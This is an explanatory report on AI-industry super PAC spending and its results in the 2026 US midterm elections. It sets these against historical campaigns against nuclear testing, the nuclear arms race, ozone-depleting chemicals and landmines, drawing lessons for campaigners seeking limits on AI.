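Both networks consist mainly of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate the spending with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation under one national set of rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.

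Leading the Future copied the methods of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish critics and reward allies in both parties. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), Leading the Future has one affiliate that supports Democrats, Think Big, and another that supports Republicans, American Mission. It also has a non-profit arm that can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors.

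Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to support candidates who want stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the network $1 million and that his company gave millions more to an associated non-profit.

### Why the spending totals differ

News reports gave very different totals for AI money in the midterms, mainly because they counted different committees and races.

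| Amount | Spender | Races and period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Both networks | Primaries, from federal records available in late October | Sledge |
| $27.38 million | Leading the Future | Primaries | UA.News |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future | General election | Stan |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future | Midterms as a whole | NDTV Profit |
| Over $63 million | Public First | Midterms as a whole, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
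| $79 million | AI super PACs | 68 House and Senate seats, whole election cycle | Stan |

The two networks' overall figures add up to $117 million, $38 million more than the $79 million in the last row. The smaller figure excludes spending on races for state office, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Public First's total may also include grants to other committees. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* mentions a $3 million grant to a group supporting Scott Wiener in California.

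The table lists about $37 million of Leading the Future's $54 million as primary and general election spending. State races and issue advertisements could account for much of the remaining $17 million or so.

Leading the Future said it had raised even larger amounts. It said its whole network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission. The network also announced $140 million in commitments, but donors can change their minds, and Brockman later backed out of a planned $25 million gift.

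### Why the win rates are weak evidence

NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won (85%), with two races still undecided at the time. Of the 17 backed by Public First, 10 won (59%). Leading the Future, which wanted less regulation, had the higher win rate, but it gave much of its support to candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI.

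Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 25% chance. It should expect about 41 winners even if its money has no effect. To estimate the effect of the money, researchers would need to know each candidate's chances before the group spent anything.

Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future told reporters that money has more effect in primaries, where it can make a candidate's name known and influence their approach to AI policy. Kalla and Broockman's results make that plausible. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had also noticed how unpopular AI had become.

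Democrats' broad success makes the results even harder to interpret. Blanton and Balara (2026), in *Fox News Voter Poll*, attribute it to frustration over the economy, inflation, tariffs and the Iran war. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterms. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, so a network's win rate in those races depended heavily on how many Democrats it backed.

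### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest over AI was the June primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. One candidate, State Assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier AI. Leading the Future made him its main target and released its first advertisement against him in December 2025.

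It later spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The two amounts total about $23 million, slightly more than the $21.3 million Sledge found in federal records. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat in the state legislature.

The industry's critics saw the campaign as an attempt to silence a regulator and frighten others. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of taking political risks to support AI safety. Other lawmakers may have noticed that a legislator who wrote a major AI law lost after an expensive campaign against him.

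Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thinks the attack on Bores backfired. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. He also noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate the defeat.

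Neither account is complete. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, so he did not lose for lack of money. But their spending, along with ordinary campaigning, could explain much of his rise in the polls. Calvin has an interest in persuading other legislators that opposing the industry is safe.

Both candidates also supported AI regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centres. AI received enormous attention in the race, but voters who wanted regulation could choose either man, so the race largely failed to meet the first condition for an issue to lose a candidate votes. The seat went to another supporter of regulation, although Congress missed the chance to gain a member with Bores's detailed knowledge of it.

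It is hard to tell whether the campaign frightened other legislators, because nobody can count the bills they decided not to write. It did not deter Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticised AI super PACs while running for the state Senate, and he won the seat.

Leading the Future lost support from two donors over the race. OpenAI employees protested against Brockman's donations, and he withdrew the planned $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

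### South Carolina, California and Colorado

Leading the Future's allies took their largest risk of the general election in South Carolina, a state President Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Darline Graham, the Republican senator, was at risk of losing by the final weeks. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC linked to the network, together spent $4.8 million to support her. NDTV Profit puts the network's spending at $4.1 million, and American Mission alone spent more than $2 million.

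Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Carson said afterwards that "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). But Andrews also campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools, and, like other Democrats, she benefited from national anger over prices and the war. The AI money arrived because Graham was already losing support, so her defeat doesn't show that the money hurt her.

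Graham received 46.5% of the vote, 3.5 points short of half. If South Carolina resembled the country, about one in sixteen of the voters who called data centres crucial or major could have made up that difference by switching. Many of them would have voted for Andrews anyway, so the proportion among persuadable voters would have to be higher. If only the 4% who ranked AI among their top two issues in June were open to switching, nearly all of them would have had to switch. The issue could have decided the race, but the available polls can't show whether it did.

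Two candidates who wrote state AI laws won House seats with Public First's support. Scott Wiener, who won in San Francisco, wrote California's law requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. His district is safely Democratic, so his victory affects who represents the party in Congress but provides little evidence about whether AI regulation appeals to Republicans.

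Manny Rutinel won Colorado's competitive 8th district after making his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. His victory is evidence that a candidate can write such a law and still win a close race, at least in a good year for Democrats. But Colorado's 2024 law mainly concerned discrimination by automated systems, so voters who liked it may not have been worried about superintelligence.

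### Technology money on both sides

The objection that the AI industry is buying influence applies to both networks. NDTV Profit calls them "unabashed promoters of AI largely backed by tech money". Public First's connection to Anthropic raises a particular concern, because strict rules can favour large AI companies. Public First's spending is also not evidence of grassroots demand, since a few wealthy donors can pay for a campaign that few voters asked for.

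Supporters of Public First can reply that candidates who favour regulation would otherwise be alone against Leading the Future's money. The rules Public First supports would also bind Anthropic, and Amodei's $1 million is less than 2% of what the network says it spent. Anthropic required that its gift to the associated non-profit not be spent on elections.

That condition offers less protection than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a non-profit's research or issue advertising, the non-profit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. The reply is stronger on policy, because a safety rule can be sensible even if a company that supports it would benefit. Publishing all donations to the non-profits on both sides would make it easier to judge how much each network depends on the companies it wants to regulate or protect from regulation.

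Winning candidates did not always agree with the donors who had supported them, either. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million on him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Donors may still gain meetings with the people they supported, and they need far fewer allies to block a bill than to pass one.

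### What the new Congress has promised

The new Congress takes office in January 2027, so in early December its incoming members could only make promises about AI. Greg Casar, who had introduced the House version of the superintelligence ban, called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". He said the Democratic majority should make protecting people's jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and won her primary with Public First's help, promised to regulate chatbots and demand federal standards for transparency and accountability.

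House progressives introduced a resolution on 29 October opposing any government bailout of AI companies if the boom collapses. It concerned the industry's finances, however, and its sponsors would have had to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

Senator Ed Markey promised so many subpoenas that technology executives would need to "plant new forests" for the paper. Investigations are the easiest of these promises to keep, because Democratic committee majorities can call executives to testify and demand company records without passing a bill. Hearings could also establish what companies knew about the summer's break-ins, which legislators would need to know before writing rules to prevent more.

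## Campaigns against nuclear tests and the nuclear arms race

Campaigners on AI have won signatures, hearings and a few seats in Congress, but no international agreement. From the 1950s, opponents of nuclear weapons campaigned against a technology that each superpower said it could not give up while the other kept building it. The superpowers eventually signed treaties, though historians still disagree about how much the campaigners contributed to them.

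### Fallout and the Baby Tooth Survey

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested hydrogen bombs in the open air, and radioactive debris came down in rain and snow. The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey original booklet* explains how strontium-90 in the debris reached children. Strontium is chemically similar to calcium, so plants take it up from the soil, cows eat the plants, and it passes through milk into bones and teeth. About half of the strontium-90 in the human diet came from milk.

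Scientists and other residents of St Louis, Missouri, founded the committee in April 1958 and started the survey that December. Baby teeth form around the time of birth and keep some of the strontium that the mother and infant absorbed then, so teeth shed years later can show how much fallout was in the diet. The physician Louise Reiss ran the collection. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, female volunteers organised "Tooth Roundups" in schools and catalogued tens of thousands of teeth a year, and the federal Public Health Service paid for a laboratory. The laboratory's radiation counter was shielded with steel from a First World War battleship, because steel that old contains no fallout that would spoil the measurements.

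Washington University's Becker Medical Library says the survey had collected almost 300,000 teeth by 1970. Strontium-90 levels were about 100 times higher in children born in 1965 than in those born in 1945, and they rose and fell with the tests. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports a 50-fold rise between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963.

These famous figures can't have influenced the test ban treaty of 1963. Children start to lose their baby teeth at about six, so a child born in 1963 had hardly any to give before 1969. Campaigners had only early results, which showed a smaller rise among children born in the 1950s. Eric Reiss, Louise's husband, presented findings to the Senate in support of the treaty. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* says that results also went to President Kennedy's science adviser,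 Jerome Wiesner, but that Kennedy was already seeking a ban.

The researchers measured exposure, and a radioactive tooth doesn't show that a child will fall ill. The survey's political value probably came as much from collecting the teeth as from the results, because thousands of parents who had sent in their children's teeth had a reason to care what the researchers found.

### SANE and Women Strike for Peace

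The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) introduced itself in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement, signed by 48 prominent Americans, that called on all countries to stop nuclear testing immediately. In *Looking Back*, the historian Lawrence Wittner argues that the concern SANE and similar groups helped create was a key factor in the testing moratorium that the three nuclear powers began in October 1958.

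Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist and former student organiser against the arms race, concludes in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) that protest in America and abroad led the Eisenhower administration to give a test ban top priority in the 1950s. He writes that President Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred other ideas, such as his "Atoms for Peace" proposal.

The moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed in August 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States and Britain followed. That November, women in about 60 American cities left their homes and jobs for a day to protest. The protest grew into a movement, Women Strike for Peace, which presented its members as mothers worried about fallout in milk. Kennedy saw some of them picketing the White House in the rain in January 1962 and told reporters he considered their message received.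 His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling, more than arms-control officials inside the government, with moving Kennedy towards the 1963 test ban treaty.

Few officials have credited campaigners so directly, though Wiesner favoured a ban himself and was speaking years later. Kennedy still resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962, three months after the women's message reached him. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* describes pressure on him from political and military advisers who feared that the Soviet Union had kept testing in secret.

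### Why the treaty came in 1963 and left out underground tests

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war and gave both leaders a strong reason to want an agreement. It also gave a campaigner the rare role of carrying a message between them. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and SANE's co-chair, was about to visit the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on behalf of the Pope, and Kennedy asked him to say that Washington sincerely wanted a test ban. Khrushchev told Cousins in December that he wanted one too.

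Negotiations then stalled over inspections. Khrushchev believed Kennedy would accept two to four a year and had persuaded his colleagues to allow two or three, so he felt betrayed when the Americans asked for more. Cousins went back in April 1963. After six hours Khrushchev accepted that the dispute was an honest misunderstanding but said the next move was Kennedy's. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a major speech about peace and drafted part of it. Kennedy gave the speech at American University on 10 June, and negotiators in Moscow agreed on a treaty by 25 July.

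The negotiators agreed so quickly because they had dropped the ban on underground tests, which was the hardest part. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so a ban on underground tests seemed to need inspectors on Soviet soil. A test in the open air releases debris that drifts across borders, where other countries can collect it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and needed no inspectors.

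The United States and Britain had offered a similar partial ban in August 1962, and Khrushchev had refused it. American protest was not much stronger a year later, so it can't explain why he changed his mind. The missile crisis is a better explanation, along with his worsening quarrel with China and the large series of atmospheric tests both sides had just completed.

Public pressure better explains why the two leaders, once they wanted an agreement, chose a test ban. Campaigners had spent six years urging governments to ban tests. They also helped with ratification through a Citizens Committee that Kennedy formed and Cousins largely directed. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

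The Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most fallout but not the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it, nearly all of them underground. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* argues that pressure to stop testing weakened once people no longer worried about fallout. Wlezien's thermostatic model would predict this. Governments did not conclude a comprehensive ban until 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

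### Randall Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg came to arms control by accident, working as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm in 1968. There she learned that talks on a complete test ban had broken down with the Americans asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviets offering three, and she wondered why the two sides hadn't settled on five.

In December 1979, Randall Forsberg told about 600 activists that peace groups should unite behind one demand, which should go further than stopping a single weapon, stop short of complete disarmament, and bind the Soviet Union as well as the United States. Some groups were then asking the United States to stop on its own, which she thought put most Americans off. She explained in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987* (1987) that people who hear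 only about the danger fall into despair, while a concrete first step gives them something to work for. The FrameWorks Institute gives AI campaigners much the same advice.

Her four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* appeared in April 1980. Its central proposal was that the superpowers adopt "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons" and of new missiles and aircraft, as quoted in the Heritage Foundation's critique, *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*. She told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral".

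Organisers kept away from Washington at first. They took the proposal to town meetings, churches and city councils, and set up their headquarters in St Louis to look politically mainstream. The national press ignored them until early 1982, when Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Ed Markey announced a freeze resolution in Congress. Most of the results below come from Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

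| Date | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Western Massachusetts | 59 of 62 towns voted in favour |
| March 1982 | Vermont | 159 of 180 town meetings voted in favour |
| 12 June 1982 | New York City | Nearly a million people attended a rally |
| August 1982 | House of Representatives | The resolution lost by two votes |
| Autumn 1982 | Ten states | Voters approved it in nine, all except Arizona |
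| May 1983 | House of Representatives | A revised resolution passed |
| Autumn 1983 | Senate | The resolution failed |

The state referendums covered about a third of the American electorate. Support crossed party lines. The historian Henry Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that in 1980 the proposal won in 30 of the 33 Massachusetts communities that voted for Ronald Reagan, who won the presidency promising a military build-up.

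Five national polls in 1983 found average support of 72% for a nuclear freeze. In California, the freeze had passed by only 52% to 48%, after Reagan and the actor Charlton Heston campaigned against it. A state and a country aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that a large majority in an AI poll may not survive organised opposition. The California campaign, which Harold Willens financed and directed, spent about $2 million on advertising. One local activist complained that the money had not built a network that could produce 100 letters at short notice.

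Congress was less committed to a freeze than the House vote suggested. The resolution that passed in May 1983 was non-binding and let the two governments decide when and how to freeze. In December 1982, Congress had held up money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credited the Freeze with this defeat for the president. But within weeks of passing the freeze resolution, the House voted to fund the missile. Forsberg said this "tore up" the movement, because it showed that representatives could endorse a freeze and pay for new weapons in the same month.

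The freeze did not decide the 1984 election either. The Democratic Party put it in its platform, but Forsberg complained that the party's leaders kept listening to experts who opposed the idea and never made it a major issue. Reagan won 49 states. The movement had collected 2.3 million petition signatures, and polls showed that a large majority supported a freeze, but it had not persuaded enough people to vote on the issue.

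### What the White House said and did

Reagan's officials took the freeze movement seriously. David Gergen, his communications director, later recalled a widespread view that the freeze was "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Robert McFarlane, who became national security adviser in 1983, said it threatened support in Congress for new weapons and perhaps Reagan's re-election. He chaired an interagency group, including the CIA and the Pentagon, that sent officials around the country to speak against the freeze. Reagan claimed in November 1982 that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

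In memos that Maar found in Reagan's presidential library, advisers recommended a subtler approach. One warned against mocking people whose support for the freeze might rest on moral conviction. Another argued for adopting the movement's language to win over part of it. The memos show that the White House was worried, but much of what the advisers proposed was public relations, which did not require the government to change its weapons.

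Some officials had talked about surviving or winning a nuclear war, but in April 1982, soon after the resolution reached Congress, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The administration had planned to delay strategic arms talks until it had modernised its weapons, but Knopf found that pressure from the Freeze made it start them sooner. The talks opened in June 1982, the month of the New York rally.

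The Freeze deserves less credit for the separate talks on medium-range missiles in Europe, which European protesters and allied governments got started. Reagan committed to these talks in May 1981, when most Americans had never heard of Forsberg's proposal. He later recalled that his secretary of state, Alexander Haig, wanted to negotiate partly because of public opinion in West Germany and other European countries, according to the History News Network.

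In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. Forsberg thought he did it to stop her movement. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended missile defence to Reagan in July 1982 as an answer to the freeze, though Reagan had been interested in the idea for years. The plan let him promise an escape from nuclear war without a freeze. If Forsberg was right, her campaign helped bring about an expensive weapons programme that she opposed. The programme became the main obstacle to a deal between Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at their 1986 summit in Reykjavik.

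### The Day After

On 20 November 1983 the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Euronews' *Culture Re-View* (2023) puts the audience at over 100 million, while researchers at the time put it at over 80 million. In a White House memo written before the broadcast, also titled *The Day After*, Hopkins (1983) predicted that the film would have a significant effect on public opinion.

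National telephone surveys conducted just before and after the broadcast found no such effect. *Before and after the day after* reports that views on nuclear war and weapons hardly changed, no new movement appeared, and the only surprise was a rise in support for Reagan. His staff had prepared for the film with newspaper articles and broadcast interviews, and the secretary of state appeared on ABC right after it to argue that Reagan's policy was the way to prevent nuclear war.

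A survey on the night of a broadcast can't detect slower changes. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) questioned the same households two weeks before *The Day After* was shown and again afterwards, asking how much nuclear war mattered to them and whether they thought their own actions could help prevent it. They disputed the impression that the film had no effect. The film may therefore have changed how much nuclear war mattered to people more than it changed their opinions. But it is weaker evidence that pictures of mass death change minds than its reputation suggests, which matters for the argument over extinction warnings about AI.

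Some accounts describe Reagan as the film's most important viewer. He watched it on 10 October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, links the film to the change in Reagan's policy towards Moscow. Gizmodo's *Reagan Thought This 1983 Nuclear Apocalypse Movie* points out that Reagan thought the film supported his existing policy of deterrence. Both readings fit the diary. His speeches became more conciliatory in January 1984, but that was the start of an election year, and he had learned that Soviet leaders might have mistaken a NATO exercise in November for preparations for an attack.

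### Who deserves credit for the INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, which a freeze would have left in place. Inspectors from each side watched the other destroy its missiles.

The case for Reagan's build-up rests on this difference. In 1981 he offered the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its planned missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its existing ones. Moscow refused. NATO began deploying its missiles in late 1983, and four years later the Soviet Union accepted roughly what Reagan had proposed. A freeze in 1982 would have given Moscow little reason to remove its missiles, since NATO would have had no equivalent missiles to trade. A former Freeze supporter writing for ZNetwork recalls hearing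 George Bush say that if the country had listened to the "nuclear freezers", the Cold War would still be going on.

But the build-up doesn't explain the timing very well. When the NATO missiles arrived, Soviet negotiators walked out. Two Soviet leaders faced those missiles without making a deal, and the treaty came only after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. He wanted to spend less on weapons, and in early 1987 he stopped insisting that Reagan restrict missile defence first.

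Wittner considers the Soviet leader Gorbachev "a movement convert". Gorbachev often met Western peace campaigners, including leaders of the Freeze, and said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. He had good reasons to flatter Western activists, whose support put pressure on the governments he was negotiating with. He also had economic reasons for cutting weapons, which had nothing to do with the activists. Still, he followed some of their advice, such as halting Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the Americans.

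Protest contributed to the zero option, though not in the way protesters intended. Stan Riveles, a retired American arms-control negotiator, says in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* that officials expected Moscow to reject the proposal and made it to win public support for deploying the missiles. When Gorbachev eventually agreed to something very similar, Reagan could hardly refuse because he had proposed it himself.

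Wittner counts three great waves of antinuclear feeling since 1945, says governments acted after each, and calls public opinion the critical factor. The historian David Patterson replied that public opinion was one of several factors. The danger of nuclear war could also explain why government action followed protest, because people protest most when war seems most likely, and the same danger gives leaders their own reason to negotiate.

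Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, tried to separate these influences statistically and found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks. The Cold War offers few such decisions, so the test can't rule out every other explanation, but his case studies agree with its result. He found that protest can get a subject onto the agenda and help a treaty through the Senate, but has little influence on the details negotiated between those stages.

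Other historians credit Reagan's private hatred of nuclear weapons. Maar objects that they ignore the domestic pressure on him. Knopf sees some evidence that the Freeze brought out this hatred, so the two explanations may overlap. In autumn 1983, Reagan told George Shultz, Haig's successor, that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

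On this evidence, the Freeze probably made the American government negotiate earlier and talk more carefully about nuclear war. It did not produce the INF Treaty, which depended on Gorbachev and on missiles that the protesters had tried to stop.

### A treaty without the nuclear powers

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and sympathetic governments later tried to make progress without the nuclear-armed countries. In July 2017, 122 governments voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its members from making, possessing or using them. It entered into force in January 2021.

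According to Knopf, the treaty's supporters knew that no nuclear-armed state or formal ally of one would join, and hoped to strengthen the norm against the weapons over time. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty has not eliminated any warheads. Knopf suggests that the meetings before the negotiations, where diplomats learned what a nuclear war would do, may have reduced the danger more than the treaty did, at least in the short run. A ban on superintelligence that the United States and China both refused to sign would have the same weakness, since most frontier AI companies work in those two countries.

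Meanwhile, the older agreements have been disappearing. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. Russia withdrew its ratification of the comprehensive test ban in 2023. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed only one extension, which ended on 5 February 2026. Even so, the world had roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads in 2025, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Arms control can therefore lead to lasting reductions, but campaigns can't assume that a signed treaty will stay in force.

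### What helped and what got in the way

Fallout was unusually easy to campaign against because it was already causing harm that scientists could measure, and its strontium-90 was in children's milk. The Freeze had to warn about a war that had not happened, though everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. Campaigners against superintelligence can point to neither a measurable harm it is already causing nor a past disaster. If they build their case on visible harms such as chatbots that hurt children, they may lose support once a law deals with those harms, as the test-ban movement did.

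Forsberg's simple demand for a freeze spread faster than any detailed treaty could have. But politicians could easily endorse it and then ignore it, and Reagan could reply that he wanted to go further and reduce weapons. AI campaigners face the same temptation to count endorsements, but a legislator's vote on a specific budget or bill is a better measure of support, as the MX vote showed.

In 1963, how much the superpowers would ban depended on what they could verify. The difficulty of verification also gave opponents of the Freeze one of their best arguments, because satellite photos can be used to count missile silos but don't show what happens inside a warhead factory. By 1987 Gorbachev was willing to admit inspectors, which made a much more intrusive treaty possible. Training an AI model is more like making warheads in a factory than exploding one in the open air, because it happens indoors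 and leaves no debris for another country to collect.

A willing government on the other side was the hardest condition for campaigners to meet. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American defence think tank, argues that disarmament activism affects democracies much more than dictatorships. If only the democracy feels the pressure, its rival may gain an advantage. Forsberg's demand that both sides stop protected the movement from the charge of unilateral disarmament but gave it no way to influence the Soviet government. Cousins could carry messages to Khrushchev, and Freeze leaders could talk to Gorbachev, because both Soviet leaders already wanted an agreement. American campaigners against superintelligence have the same problem with the Chinese government, because they cannot offer it votes or organise marches in China.

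## Campaigns on ozone, landmines, gene splicing and modified crops

Governments made nuclear weapons for their own use, so antinuclear campaigners had no customers to win over and few companies to divide. Campaigners against ozone-depleting chemicals and genetically modified crops could try to win over customers and divide companies. Opponents of landmines bypassed the great powers, and one American city wrote its own rules for gene splicing. The results ranged from a treaty that nearly eliminated ozone-depleting chemicals to the near-disappearance of modified crops from European farms, though most scientists who study those crops consider them safe.

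### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers liked CFCs for spray cans and refrigerators because they don't burn and hardly react with anything. Because they are so unreactive, CFCs don't break down in the lower atmosphere and drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), then loses it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The chlorine comes out unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

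Molina and Rowland called for a boycott and a ban on CFCs in sprays before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. Manufacturers bought newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents.

Consumers could respond easily, because roll-on deodorants and pump sprays did the same job. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975) record an assemblyman's intern explaining that not all spray cans needed CFCs. NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest* shows that in June 1975 Oregon became the first state to ban CFCs in sprays. That same month, Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American maker of aerosol sprays, said it would stop using them.

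Johnson Wax, now SC Johnson, announced the decision in a full-page newspaper advertisement. According to the company, the advertisement promised new labels saying that its cans contained no fluorocarbons "claimed to harm the ozone layer". SC Johnson (2007) says the change forced it out of the aerosol business in several countries. This is the company's own account of a decision it still advertises, and the label gave it an advantage over competitors. But once a large manufacturer had managed without CFCs, it was hard for the rest of the industry to argue that they were indispensable.

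CFC emissions from American sprays fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978). That is a drop of about 41% before the federal ban began in October 1978. Consumers weren't responsible for the whole decline. Federal agencies had proposed the phase-out in October 1976, so manufacturers could anticipate it, and hydrocarbon propellants such as butane were cheaper than CFCs.

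Boycotts could do little about the other uses of CFCs. According to the CPSC, the American consumer safety agency, 40% of CFC emissions came from products such as air conditioners and refrigerators, for which shoppers had no alternative. Those uses kept growing, and most other countries went on using CFCs in sprays. By the mid-1980s world production had nearly returned to its 1974 level.

### Why DuPont changed its position

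In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on the remaining uses of CFCs. Producers and their industrial customers formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight the limits, arguing that the science was unsettled and that regulating only American companies would help foreign competitors. The Reagan administration shelved the proposal, and DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes.

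Within a few years the industry reversed its position. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986 the Alliance said it would accept an international limit on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont soon went further and supported a limit on worldwide emissions. DuPont also said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the century.

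In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credits a combination of causes, including scientists, an informed public, the United Nations and American leadership. He stresses that governments acted before anyone had proved that CFCs were causing damage. Negotiators set aside the already famous ozone hole because scientists had not yet established its cause. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives more weight to a large international scientific assessment in 1986, which narrowed the dispute enough that opponents could no longer call the whole theory speculative.

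Commercial interest is the most popular alternative explanation. Some European officials suspected that DuPont had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty that would force everyone to buy them. DuPont did expect to profit from substitutes, but it had cut back its research on them years earlier, which counts against the simplest version of that suspicion. Parson finds that most of the progress on substitutes came after the treaty, because the limits gave companies a reason to develop them.

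A lawsuit probably did more to change the industry's position. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA in 1984, and the settlement set a deadline for the agency to decide on new rules. American companies had already lost most of the spray market at home, and they faced further limits that their European rivals might escape. The companies had resisted national rules because foreign competitors could free-ride on them, but a treaty would bind the Europeans too, which gave the companies a reason to support international rules.

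A full ban on CFCs came later, and the science was decisive in bringing it about. Early in March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs. On 15 March, an international panel reported that ozone was declining over much of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production, and every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

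Consumers therefore removed the easiest source of emissions in one country and gave American companies a reason to want equal rules abroad. Consumers couldn't have produced the treaty without a lawsuit and a scientific consensus.

### A landmine treaty without the great powers

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close, and it can remain dangerous for decades after a war. In the early 1990s aid organisations estimated that mines killed or injured about 26,000 people a year, most of them civilians. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, with Jody Williams as its coordinator, and more than 1,000 eventually joined. Surgeons, mine clearers and people who had lost limbs could describe the harm from experience. In January 1997, photographs of Diana, Princess of Wales, walking through an Angolan minefield appeared around the world.

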